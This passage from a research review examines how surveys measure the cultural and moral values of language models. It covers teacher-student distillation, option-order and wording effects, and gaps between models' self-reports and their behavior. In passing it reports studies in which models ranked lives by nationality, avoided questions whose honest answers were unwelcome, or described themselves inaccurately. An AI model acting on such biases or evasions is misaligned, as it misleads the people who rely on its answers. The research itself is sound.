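Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues blame a shortage of text that reflects Indian culture. Western internet users wrote most of the web text that models learn from, and the datasets used to adapt models to India are small or translated. The developers of three of the Indian models, Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra, machine-translated English instruction datasets into Indian languages. An Indian company seems to have trained Krutrim-2 from scratch, an exception to the pattern of adapting a global model. Krutrim-2 also leans strongly towards the United States, so a model doesn't seem to need a Western starting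 model to lean that way.

Translated instruction data could also carry a teacher's values. A developer who translates a model-written instruction set such as Alpaca into Hindi is distilling from the model that wrote it, perhaps without thinking of it as distillation. The study doesn't separate translated human writing from translated model writing, so it can't show how much of the American tilt came from a teacher model in this way.

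A shortage of Indian text explains why Sarvam-M did not move towards Indian values, but not why it ended up further from them than Mistral, the model it started from. General damage from fine-tuning is a possible cause, but one result counts against it. On a test of etiquette, Sarvam-M was less accurate than Mistral on Indian norms (35% against 61%) but 4 points more accurate on American norms. The test had only 29 Indian questions, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

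An experiment could separate the explanations by training copies of one starting model on equal amounts of three kinds of Hindi text: translated answers from a model with known stances, translated answers from English-speaking people, and answers that Indians wrote in Hindi. If scarce Indian text is the whole problem, the first two copies should give about the same answers. If the teacher matters, the first copy should move towards that teacher's answers on individual questions, including those where the teacher disagrees with most Americans.

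### Large and small models from one developer

Developers often sell a large model and cheaper small ones under the same name, but a shared name doesn't establish that the small ones were distilled from the large one. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) provides the closest survey evidence to a teacher-student comparison. It tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on 55 World Values Survey (WVS) questions that divide countries sharply. Across the 52 questions that both models answered, their scores correlated at 0.956 and differed by 0.41 scale points on average. Sonnet's correlation with Germany, the country most like it, was 0.861.

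Pourdavood attributes the shared profile to the written principles, or constitution, that Anthropic uses in training. This explanation is plausible, but the study includes no Claude model trained without a constitution, and it has no evidence that Haiku learned from Sonnet.

Part of the match may come from how both models use the scales. Sonnet rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 for justifiability and the death penalty 1, and Haiku gave extreme answers on the same questions. Any two models that choose the most tolerant option will agree closely, whoever made them. The questions also have scales of different lengths, from two points to eleven, which can by itself raise a correlation between raw scores. To interpret the 0.956 correlation, we would need the correlation between Sonnet and another company's model on the same 55 questions, which the study doesn't provide.

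One of the paper's main findings is that Sonnet's answers fell outside the range of the 90 countries' averages on 31 of 47 questions. Such answers may still be common among individuals. A country's average can't reach 10 unless everyone answers 10, but many individual Danes or Swedes may well give that answer.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family shows more variation. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, gave the second Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-2) to the full, mini and nano versions before fine-tuning them for other purposes. They rescaled the 1-to-5 ratings so that −0.5 means the model fully endorses a foundation and 0.5 is the opposite extreme. The table gives the average scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

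| Foundation | Full | Mini | Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.50 (0.00) | −0.50 (0.00) | −0.30 (0.10) |
| Equality | 0.23 (0.20) | 0.04 (0.26) | 0.00 (0.17) |
| Proportionality | −0.34 (0.18) | −0.43 (0.11) | −0.22 (0.14) |
| Loyalty | −0.11 (0.21) | −0.28 (0.19) | −0.20 (0.10) |
| Authority | −0.31 (0.16) | −0.24 (0.16) | −0.20 (0.10) |
| Purity | 0.23 (0.24) | 0.10 (0.35) | −0.06 (0.18) |
| All six | −0.14 (0.17) | −0.22 (0.18) | −0.16 (0.13) |

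The overall averages for the full and nano models differ by 0.02, but their scores on individual foundations differ by an average of 0.17, or about 0.7 points on the original scale. The largest gap, 0.29 on purity, is more than a full point on that scale.

How clearly the purity gap exceeds chance depends on how independent the repeated ratings are. Each model rated six purity statements ten times. If all 60 ratings were independent, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.24²/60 + 0.18²/60) = 0.04. If the repeats added no information, it would be √(0.24²/6 + 0.18²/6) = 0.12, and the gap would be a little over twice the standard error. The difference on care is clearer, since the full and mini models gave the highest possible rating every time and nano did not.

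Most of nano's scores are closer to the middle of the scale than the full model's. A small model with milder moral views would produce this pattern, but so would one that shares the full model's views and sometimes answers at random. The paper says only that the three models "share a training lineage", so nobody can tell from these scores whether nano is an imperfect student or a separately trained model.

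Rystrøm and colleagues report that the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 learned from a more capable teacher, while the 27-billion version had ordinary pretraining. They asked these three models and three from OpenAI to imagine surveying people in English, Danish, Dutch or Portuguese, and correlated the imagined opinions with real ones from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

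A regression related this cultural match to each model's benchmark scores in the same language. Gemma models with higher scores matched local opinion better in all four languages. For OpenAI's models, the relationship was positive in English (a coefficient of 0.11), negative in Dutch (−0.19) and not significant in the other two. Gemma's result can't be attributed to the presence or absence of distillation, because the two distilled models are also the two smallest. The study also didn't test their teacher.

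The most useful result for distillation research may be the coefficient for self-consistency, which measures how steadily a model repeats its own stances. The coefficient of 0.62 implies that a model whose consistency is 0.2 higher will match human opinion better by about 0.12, a large difference given that the best match in the study was only around 0.4. A student that gives steadier answers than before could therefore seem to have moved closer to a population's views when it had mostly become less noisy.

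### Rival explanations of a shared profile

Models can resemble each other for reasons unrelated to a teacher. They are trained on overlapping collections of web text, which contain the same arguments about abortion or military rule in roughly the same proportions. Companies also give their annotators similar instructions, which tend to favor tolerant, even-handed answers. Liu, Kaneko and Chu found that R1's closeness to different countries followed much the same pattern as GPT-4's, and either cause could explain this.

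Undisclosed training is harder to account for. A developer may have trained on another company's outputs without saying so, or collected chatbot answers from the web without knowing it. A resemblance between supposedly unrelated models is therefore ambiguous, and these models are a weaker baseline because they may have learned from the same teacher as the student.

A partial remedy is to remove what most models have in common by subtracting the average answer of many models from the teacher's and the student's answers to each question, then correlating the remainders. If teacher and student both rate homosexuality at 10 and the average model rates it at 9.8, their agreement is almost no evidence of inheritance. If they rate divorce at 3 and 4 when the average is 8, the evidence is much stronger. For Claude or GPT-4.1, though, the correlation would still reflect everything else that a company's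 models share, such as its annotators and its written principles.

The R1 family avoids much of that problem because its students began as other companies' models. A researcher could take questions that R1 and the original Llama answer differently, and check which model's answers the Llama student's are closer to. Shared web text can't explain a move from Llama's answers to R1's, since the student was already pretrained. Training on any long reasoning might still shift a model's answers, so the test would need a second copy of Llama trained on solutions from a different reasoning model.

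## How much do the answers change when only the wording of the question changes?

Listing the answer options in reverse, or asking for an option's text instead of its number, can change a language model's answers as much as answers differ between countries. This is a problem for any survey of a model, but especially for comparing a teacher with its student, because large and small models seldom react to a format change in the same way.

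### Format effects beside differences between countries

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested three assumptions behind surveys of models' cultural values: that answers stay the same when only the format changes, that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and that a prompt can make a model answer like people from a given country. The study used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. Newer models have since replaced all five.

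To test the first assumption, they took 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions with four ordered options, listed the options in ascending or descending order, and asked for either the number or the text of the chosen option. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data was 0.114, and changing the format often shifted a model's answers by more than that. One step on a four-point scale is 0.33, so a model shifts by 0.114 if it moves one step in the same direction on about a third of the questions.

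The true shifts may be even larger than reported, because the published formula multiplies each condition's average by its share of the samples before subtracting. With two conditions of equal size, a difference of 0.20 would come out as 0.10. But the researchers describe the result as a plain difference, so it isn't clear which they calculated.

A hiring task tested values less directly. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, to make 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The five models then rated the letters. Switching between four-, five- and six-point scales had small effects (0.03 to 0.09). Asking for two or three sentences of reasoning had an effect of 0.77 on the long-term orientation pairs but only 0.015 on the power distance pairs. The prompt's instructions put reasoning before the rating, but its answer template put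 the rating first, so some of the reasoning may have come too late to affect the rating.

To test the second assumption, Khan and colleagues had the models answer Hofstede's 24 questions as people from 65 countries. They grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, regrouped them using fewer dimensions, and checked how well the groupings agreed. With only a few dimensions, agreement was close to chance. The same was true of real survey data, so this is a weakness of Hofstede's dimensions as much as of the models. A student that matches its teacher on individualism may therefore not match it on indulgence.

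Persona prompts did badly on the third test. When the models answered as people from the 15 countries, their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as the countries were from each other. A prompt optimised on half of the questions reduced this ratio to 1.94. Part of the distance is probably inherent in the comparison, because a single model resembles an individual respondent more than a national average.

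### Option order and labels

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner had already documented the problem in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023). They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which asks about matters such as schooling and health insurance. The models tended to choose whichever option was labeled "A", and this tendency was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer.

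When the researchers averaged each model's answers over many random orders, the base models split their answers almost evenly on every question, and most of the differences between models disappeared. The answers of instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question, but GPT-4's were still closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

An even split is a reasonable answer from a model asked about its health insurance. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found that, on opinion questions from Pew and the WVS, the groups that seemed closest to the models were usually those whose own members were most evenly divided. A closeness score can therefore reflect how divided a population is more than it reflects the model.

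Order effects persisted in later models, though the favoured position changed. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) put WVS questions to nine models in over 167,000 simulated interviews. All nine favoured the last option. When the researchers moved an option from first to last, Llama-3.3-70B chose it 118% more often and Llama-3.1-8B 2,027% more often. A rise that large means the 8B model had rarely chosen the option when it was listed first.

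A model with a small order effect can still give unstable answers. Llama-3.2-1B chose the moved option only 4.6% more often, but on average it reproduced its original answer distribution on fewer than 5% of questions after a change of any kind. The 70-billion-parameter model often did so on more than 50%.

Williams and colleagues measured the order effect on a scale from 0 to 1, which is easier to compare with human data. Reversing the options moved the average answer of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, by about 0.20. That is nearly twice the spread between countries in the GlobalOpinionQA data, although the two studies used different questions.

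The labels also affect the answers. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on factual questions and on survey questions, including some from the WVS. They changed one feature at a time. For each question, they calculated the share of versions that produced the most common answer, so a score of 1 means the answer never changed.

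| What changed | Factual questions | Survey questions |
|---|---|---|
| Layout, such as spacing and separators | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Option labels | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Synonyms | 0.94 | 0.93 |

They also report scores of 0.49 and 0.33 for option order, which look too low. With four options, 0.33 is not far above the lowest possible score, and models that can answer a factual question correctly shouldn't change their answer so often when the options are reordered. A perfectly consistent model would also get a low score if the scoring compared letters without mapping them back to the options' content.

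### Paraphrases and forced choices

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined the effect of prompts that force a model to take sides. The Political Compass Test has 62 propositions, each with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. Of 12 earlier papers that gave the test to language models, 10 used prompts meant to make the model pick an option.

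Without such a prompt, none of the ten models tested picked an option every time. The most compliant model picked one on about 76% of propositions, and four models never did. The researchers read 100 of the invalid answers and found that 63% gave arguments for both sides and only 6% were refusals. Forcing produced an answer from some models, but the two versions of GPT-4 hardly ever complied, even when the prompt claimed that the user would otherwise lose their job.

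They then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B for their opinions in ten near-identical ways. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" the proposition, moved it from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4) on the compass, where both axes run from −10 to 10. Those two positions are farther apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump were on the same test in 2020. GPT-3.5 agreed with 23 of the 62 propositions under one paraphrase and disagreed with them under another. Mistral 7B did the same for 14.

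In the last test, the models had to take a clear stance in free text, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 changed sides on 19 propositions and Mistral on 23, always from agreeing in multiple choice to disagreeing in free text. Random instability would have produced changes in both directions, so at least one of the formats must bias answers in a consistent direction.

The multiple-choice format could encourage agreement, as it does in people. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that rephrasing questions as yes/no questions significantly changed the answers across models, tasks and languages. A student that has become more or less likely to answer yes would therefore seem to have changed its opinions on any questionnaire that asks whether it agrees with a series of statements.

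Forcing a model to choose can also produce a preference it would not otherwise express. An earlier paper had reported that GPT-4o valued lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues asked it to choose between saving a person from one country and a person from another, for every pair among 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no middle option, it ranked some countries above others. On a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" every time. The four-point ranking might still matter for an AI system that has to choose, but it is weak evidence of how the model would answer if it could decline.

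Moral tests have the same weakness. Oh and Demberg report in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that the way earlier studies presented the options confounded their results.

### System prompts, languages and reasoning

Won, Jang and Kim (2026) found in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* that current models still show these effects. They tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each model answered 18 dilemmas 40 times each, replying with a single letter. The options were in one order half of the time and reversed the other half.

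Adding a system prompt of the kind used for AI agents changed Opus's probability of choosing a given side by 0.17 on average, and Claude Sonnet 5's by 0.13. Opus declined to give a letter in 85 of 720 attempts without the system prompt and in none with it.

Even the software used to reach a model affected its answers. Opus's probabilities differed by 0.31 on average between Anthropic's command-line tool and direct access, and its preferred side changed on 4 of the 18 dilemmas. GPT-5.5's probabilities differed by only 0.008 between two access routes but by 0.25 through a third.

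The language of the question can also change the answers, though not in a consistent direction. Liu, Kaneko and Chu asked DeepSeek-R1 their WVS questions in both English and Chinese. Its score for closeness to Chinese opinion was 0.817 in English and 0.850 in Chinese, an increase of nearly a third of the gap between its scores for the countries it matched best and worst in English. GPT-5 came no closer to German opinion when asked in German (0.880) than in English (0.883).

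*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared three models on personal dilemmas in seven languages. Claude's answers were more collectivist in users' native languages than in English, Gemini's were more individualist, and GPT-5.4's did not change. A teacher and student that match in English could therefore differ in Hindi without any further training.

Asking a question in another language does not reliably make a model's answers reflect the values of the people who speak that language. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, gave GPT-4o-mini moral questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart in the languages of the original surveys. The answers varied by language, but languages from the same family did not clearly group together, and the answers matched local opinion best in English-speaking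 and Western European countries.

Letting a model reason before it answers makes its choice depend less on the order of the options. Won and colleagues call a model "position-locked" on a dilemma if it mostly gives the same letter in both orders, and so changes sides when the options are swapped. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was position-locked on all 18 dilemmas when the software left it little room to reason, and on 22% with reasoning enabled. Opus, accessed directly, was position-locked on 39% without reasoning and 22% with it.

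These results look inconsistent with *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), which found that DeepSeek-V4 performed almost equally well regardless of the correct answer's position among the options, even without reasoning. The difference may come from the model version, the software or the questions. A dilemma designed to be balanced has no correct answer to guide the model's choice, which leaves it little basis for choosing besides the option letters. If the questions do explain the difference, a model can pass a position test on factual questions and still fail one on values.

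Under the same settings, Opus reasoned before answering in 78% of attempts when the dilemmas were in English and 21% when they were in Korean. A difference between its English and Korean answers could therefore come from how often it reasoned.

### A gap without a change of stance

Suppose a teacher and its student would each choose "support" for a proposal 60% of the time if the order of the options had no effect. Listing an option first raises the teacher's rate of choosing it by 2 percentage points and the smaller student's rate by 15.

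| | "Support" listed first | "Support" listed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Student | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Student minus teacher | +0.13 | −0.13 | 0.00 |

A researcher who used only one order would report that the student had drifted 13 points, towards support with the first order or away from it with the second. Averaging over both orders removes the apparent drift.

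Asking more questions with the answer options in a single order would not reduce the error. If the options always run from "very important" to "not at all important", a preference for the first option raises every importance rating, however many questions there are.

Distillation can change how strongly a student favours an option because of its place in the list. The base models in the opinion-poll experiment picked the first option almost every time before their opinion training. If a student starts like this and learns from its teacher's multiple-choice answers to choose by content, its survey answers will change a great deal, and the change will look like value drift when its scores before and after distillation are compared. A control student corrects for this only if it was trained on the same answer format, because a control trained on essays might keep choosing the first option.

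Comparing the students of two opposed teachers is safer because most format effects cancel out. Format effects remain if the teachers pass on different habits with option numbers, as may have happened with WinoGrande.

### When averaging hides the bias

The averages in the table above are exact because each model's bias adds the same amount to the probability of whichever option comes first. A bias might instead multiply the odds, and then averaging over the two orders corrects only part of it. For example, a 60% probability of support means odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If the student's preference for the first option multiplies these odds by 4, they become 6 when "support" comes first and 1.5/4 = 0.375 when it comes second. The table below converts these odds to probabilities and includes stronger preferences for the first option.

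| Student's preference for the first option | "Support" first | "Support" second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Multiplies odds by 4 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Multiplies odds by 20 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Always chooses first | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The stronger the position bias, the closer the average gets to 0.50, so a student that is more affected by position than its teacher looks more neutral. Taking the square root of the product of the two odds avoids this. For the second row, √(6 × 0.375) = 1.5, and odds of 1.5 correspond to the original 60%. This correction needs accurate probabilities, and it can't recover anything from a model that always chooses the first option.

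Opus did this on one of the dilemmas, answering "B" in all 20 attempts in each order, so its average was exactly 0.50. Won and colleagues also calculated how far each model's averages were from 0.50, on a scale where 0 means perfectly balanced and 1 means always choosing the same side. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.06 when it was locked on every dilemma, which made it look as if it had almost no preferences, but it scored 0.63 with reasoning enabled.

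They recommend reporting the share of locked questions next to every average and comparing it with the share expected by chance. In their design, a model that chose at random would appear locked on about 34% of questions. With only 18 dilemmas, Opus's 61% was clearly above this level, but Sonnet's 50% was not. A distillation study would apply this check to the teacher, the student and the control, because a balanced teacher and a locked student would otherwise seem to agree perfectly.

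### Answers that survive rewording

Many answers change only slightly when the question is reworded. *The Generation Gap* (2024) asked 249 WVS questions in eight ways each. The answer changed at least once on 56.3% of the questions, but on 95.5% of them, more than half of the answers fell on one option or its neighbours. In the Political Compass experiment, GPT-3.5 and Mistral stayed economically left-wing and socially libertarian under all ten paraphrases, although their exact positions moved a long way. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends its use of the test by citing earlier evidence that models lean in the same political direction on many questionnaires.

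The direction of a strong lean is therefore easier to establish than its size. Won and colleagues found that when two models clearly chose opposite sides of a dilemma, the difference largely survived their checks. This helps when comparing Grok with GPT-5.5, but less so when studying distillation, where the question is often how large a difference is. The average gaps between students in the opinion-poll experiment were 1 to 5.6 percentage points, far smaller than the 20-point order effect in Phi-3-mini.

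Researchers can reduce the problem by using many versions of each question. Johnson wrote 6 to 20 versions of each WVS item after finding that even capitalising "God" could change the answers. Software such as *QSTN* (2025) can reverse the options, change the labels and paraphrase the questions automatically. For a teacher-student comparison, both models and the control should get the same versions, with every wording in both option orders. Researchers can then calculate the gap for each version. The wording is an unlikely explanation if the gap is positive in 19 of 20 versions, but if it is positive in only 11, the average gap means little even if it isn't zero.

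Rewording a question cannot remove a bias that all the versions share. Twenty paraphrases that all force a choice will not detect that a student has started declining to answer, and twenty English paraphrases will not measure how it answers in Korean. Paraphrasing also does not vary whether the model is asked to reason first or how its answer is selected. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found that asking for reasoning first, or sampling answers instead of taking the most likely one, significantly changed how closely models matched human WVS answers.

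The versions also have to mean the same thing, because a model that gives different answers to different questions isn't being inconsistent. Rupprecht and colleagues used a Gemini model to write their paraphrases, and they warn that some may have changed the meaning of the question.

Even a perfect set of paraphrases doesn't settle which question format to trust when different formats give different results. Röttger and colleagues recommend choosing the format that matches how people will use the model, and limiting the conclusions to that use. For a student that will work as a chatbot, this makes free writing the main test. Multiple choice is easier to run and score, but it can show a gap between teacher and student that users would never see, or miss one that they would.

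## Do a model's survey answers show what it values?

If a student model's answers support a proposal under every wording, with the options in either order, and in both essays and multiple choice, the format doesn't explain the answers. But a researcher who concludes that the student values what the proposal protects still assumes that the model's answers to related questions are consistent with each other, that they predict its behavior outside a survey, and that a question means the same to the model as to a person. These assumptions bear on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users claim it measures. A questionnaire that works well on thousands of people may have little construct validity for a language model.

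### Consistent answers and coherent preferences

An early test of consistency, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024), compared models' answers across paraphrases, translations, question formats and related questions on the same topic, using 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as the human participants, or more so. They were least consistent on contested topics. On a scale where 0.46 means completely reversing the answer, the larger Llama 3 scored about 0.4 for euthanasia and 0 for women's rights.

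The comparison with people favors the models, because the researchers had option probabilities for the models but only one answer per question from each person. If a model's support falls from 60% to 40%, that counts as a small change, while an equally torn person may be scored as completely reversing their view. The same scoring could help explain why base models seemed more consistent than fine-tuned ones, since a model that splits its probability evenly on every question would score as perfectly consistent. Moore and colleagues treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for having a value.

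Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make a stronger claim, that value systems have emerged in language models. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which the model preferred. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with mean μ and variance σ², so that the probability of preferring x to y is

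P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. The better one set of utilities predicts all the choices, the more coherent the preferences.

Larger models had more coherent preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triples. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activations. When the largest models answered open-ended questions, they picked the outcome with the highest utility just over 60% of the time.

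A low cycle rate shows that a model follows a stable rule, but not which rule. A model that always chose the more conventional-sounding outcome would also produce no cycles. Results depend on the answer options too, since GPT-4o's ranking of lives by nationality disappeared when Khan and colleagues let it answer "no preference".

The sizes of the utilities may be less reliable than their order. If a person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, $10 should compensate them for getting the second instead of the first. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found that models' estimates of such amounts did not fit any single utility function. This is a reason for caution about Mazeika and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, which depends on utilities having meaningful sizes.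 It doesn't refute their work, because the models were judging someone else's preferences.

*Utility Engineering* also found that larger models' utilities resembled one another, even across model families. A match between a teacher's and a student's utilities is therefore as weak a sign of transfer as a match between their survey answers.

### Stated values and chosen actions

People often fail to act on the values they state, so a fair test judges models against people. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared answers to a 40-item version of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire with choices in everyday scenarios. The average correlation was 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people, so by this measure, models' stated values match their choices only slightly less well than people's do.

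But models also gave much more uniform answers to the questionnaire than people did. Excluding Gemini, the answers of every pair of models correlated above 0.85, so a correlation of 0.9 between a teacher and its student on this questionnaire would be unremarkable.

That study mostly tests whether a model that ranks kindness above power also makes choices that reflect that ranking. To study drift, researchers need to know whether a model that scores higher than another on a trait also behaves differently. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this with a questionnaire written for language models about habits such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers. The answers were stable and yielded five reliable factors. People then rated samples of the models' ordinary responses for the same traits.

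The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was 0.09. Noise in the ratings doesn't explain this, because correlations of 0.55 to 0.78 were still possible despite it. For caution, the trait on which raters agreed best, the correlation was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded. Verbosity was a partial exception, at 0.40. With only 25 models, the individual correlations are imprecise, but the average is low enough to rule out a moderately good match.

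On a factor that covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request, models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but only 0.18 with human ratings. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). If it holds up, a researcher who checks a student's survey answers against its essays, as scored by another model such as GPT-4o, could find agreement that human readers would not confirm.

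*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) compared the values that models stated with the dialogue they wrote for 4,941 scenarios. It found consistent mismatches, even when the models first reasoned explicitly about the values involved.

The most direct challenge to reading utilities as values is Zhou and Ackerman's *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They first replicated the coherence result in seven models, where fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. Then they asked each model to write an essay, a grant abstract, an incident report or a translation for a competition whose sponsor would fund a given outcome if the model won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's ranking. If the ranking motivated the model, its work should have been better when the outcome was one it ranked highly.

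Judges who didn't know which outcome the work was for preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models had room to improve, because they produced the better text in 76.8% of comparisons when told how important it was to do well. They also responded to some consequences, since work done for a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause.

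One could reply that developers train models to be equally diligent for everyone, just as a good translator's work doesn't get worse when the client's cause is dull. The models may also have treated the sponsor as fictional. The rankings might therefore still guide other choices, but these replies aren't evidence that they do.

Preferences can be easier to detect when the choice has an immediate consequence. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, by Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), 20 models had to start work on whichever task they chose. More capable models made more coherent choices, as in *Utility Engineering*. The models chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, choosing them over otherwise similar ones an estimated 14% or so of the time.

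All 20 models ranked requests for ethical judgement low. A moral questionnaire that requires an answer to every item can't record this preference. A teacher and student might therefore give identical answers about euthanasia, even though one of them would avoid the subject if it could.

In Tang and Yen's study, students distilled from opposed teachers differed in harm avoidance but not consistently in compliance with harmful requests, so a result on one kind of behaviour doesn't establish drift in another.

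### Questions that may mean something else to a model

A test has measurement invariance if its items relate to the measured trait in the same way in both groups. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, express the condition in terms of probabilities. With x for the answer, w for the trait and g for the group, it is

P(x | w, g) = P(x | w)

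Once we know how extraverted respondents are, knowing whether they are people or models should not help us predict their answers.

The models of 2023 clearly failed this test. They often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. Their answers also lacked the five-factor structure that personality questionnaires reliably find in people. Sühr and colleagues conclude that a model's score on such a questionnaire can't be interpreted the way a person's can.

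Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, found a similar problem in 56 more recent models. They split each answer into the trait w and a response bias b, a tendency towards one end of the scale whatever the item asks. Agreeing with "I worry about things" indicates neuroticism, while agreeing with "I keep my cool" indicates the reverse. If m is the middle of the scale, the average answers to ordinary and reversed items should be

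ordinary = w + b

reversed = (2m − w) + b

The trait score is m, the midpoint of the scale, plus half the difference between the ordinary-item average and the reversed-item average, and the bias is the mean of the two averages minus m. On a five-point scale, where m is 3, a model that averages 4.4 on ordinary items and 2.8 on reversed ones has a trait score of 3.8 and a bias of 0.6.

If respondents differ mainly in the trait being measured, those who give high numbers to ordinary items should give low numbers to reversed items, where agreement indicates less of the trait. Among people, the correlations between the two kinds of items were −0.69 to −0.82 across five personality traits. Among models, they were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81. Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the systematic differences between models, compared with 9–16% between people. Five models each gave the same number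 to every personality item.

Listing the answer scale in reverse order didn't remove the pattern. Replacing self-descriptions with choices between gambles didn't remove it either, because models can favour an option's label or position there too. Meyer and colleagues tested personality and attitudes to risk, so the figures may differ for cultural values. Their method would be easy to apply to values, though researchers would have to write reverse-worded versions of items that lack them.

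Another shared tendency affects answers to questionnaires that supposedly measure different things. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires, including some on values. One component explained 47.1% of the variation in the scores. Models at one end were more likely to attribute feelings and bodily sensations to themselves, and those at the other tended to give socially desirable answers. These two properties explain only part of the component, but they matter for surveys of values. The Inglehart–Welzel map includes questions about happiness and abortion, so a student that learned to deny having feelings could move on the map without changing its view of abortion.

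Measuring models' values may also require a different set of traits from the one used for people. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) derived five value factors for models and compared them with Schwartz's ten values. Social responsibility correlated at 0.65 with benevolence, a good match, but rationality correlated at no more than 0.47 with any of the ten.

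Human surveys don't fully meet the standard either. *GYROval* (2026) describes a dispute over the emancipative values index, which Christian Welzel built from World Values Survey questions. Boris Sokolov found that only the pro-choice part of the index is invariant across countries. Welzel considers strict invariance too demanding for comparing countries. Some other measures do better. According to *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), earlier research found metric invariance for a shortened Portrait Values Questionnaire in Europe. Metric invariance means that answers rise equally steeply with the trait in each group, though their starting levels may differ.

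Some comparisons between Danes and Jordanians fail the same test, so it would be unfair to dismiss surveys of models for failing it. The failure is more serious for models, though, because researchers can usually assume that a person who agrees with a statement will disagree with its opposite, but they have to check whether a model does.

### Internal representations

Researchers can test whether a model's answers depend on more than the surface features of a question by examining its internal activations. Yu and colleagues searched the activations of 14 models for directions that correspond to the moral foundations of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, they averaged the activations produced by short scenarios about it and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios. The resulting directions, including those from base models, also distinguished Reddit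 posts that people had labelled with different moral concerns. Models therefore seem to learn these moral distinctions in pretraining, although later training changes them.

The researchers then pushed the activations along each direction while the models answered the second Moral Foundations Questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose or fell steadily with the strength of the push. Answers to Schwartz's questionnaire and to a question about political ideology also shifted in ways one would expect from moral psychology.

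This is good evidence that models' answers can depend on general moral concepts, but weaker evidence that the models hold the corresponding values. A direction might represent what a scenario is about, and making loyalty more prominent could raise loyalty ratings even in a model that doesn't consistently value loyalty. All the moral outcomes were also questionnaire answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the directions affect how the models behave.

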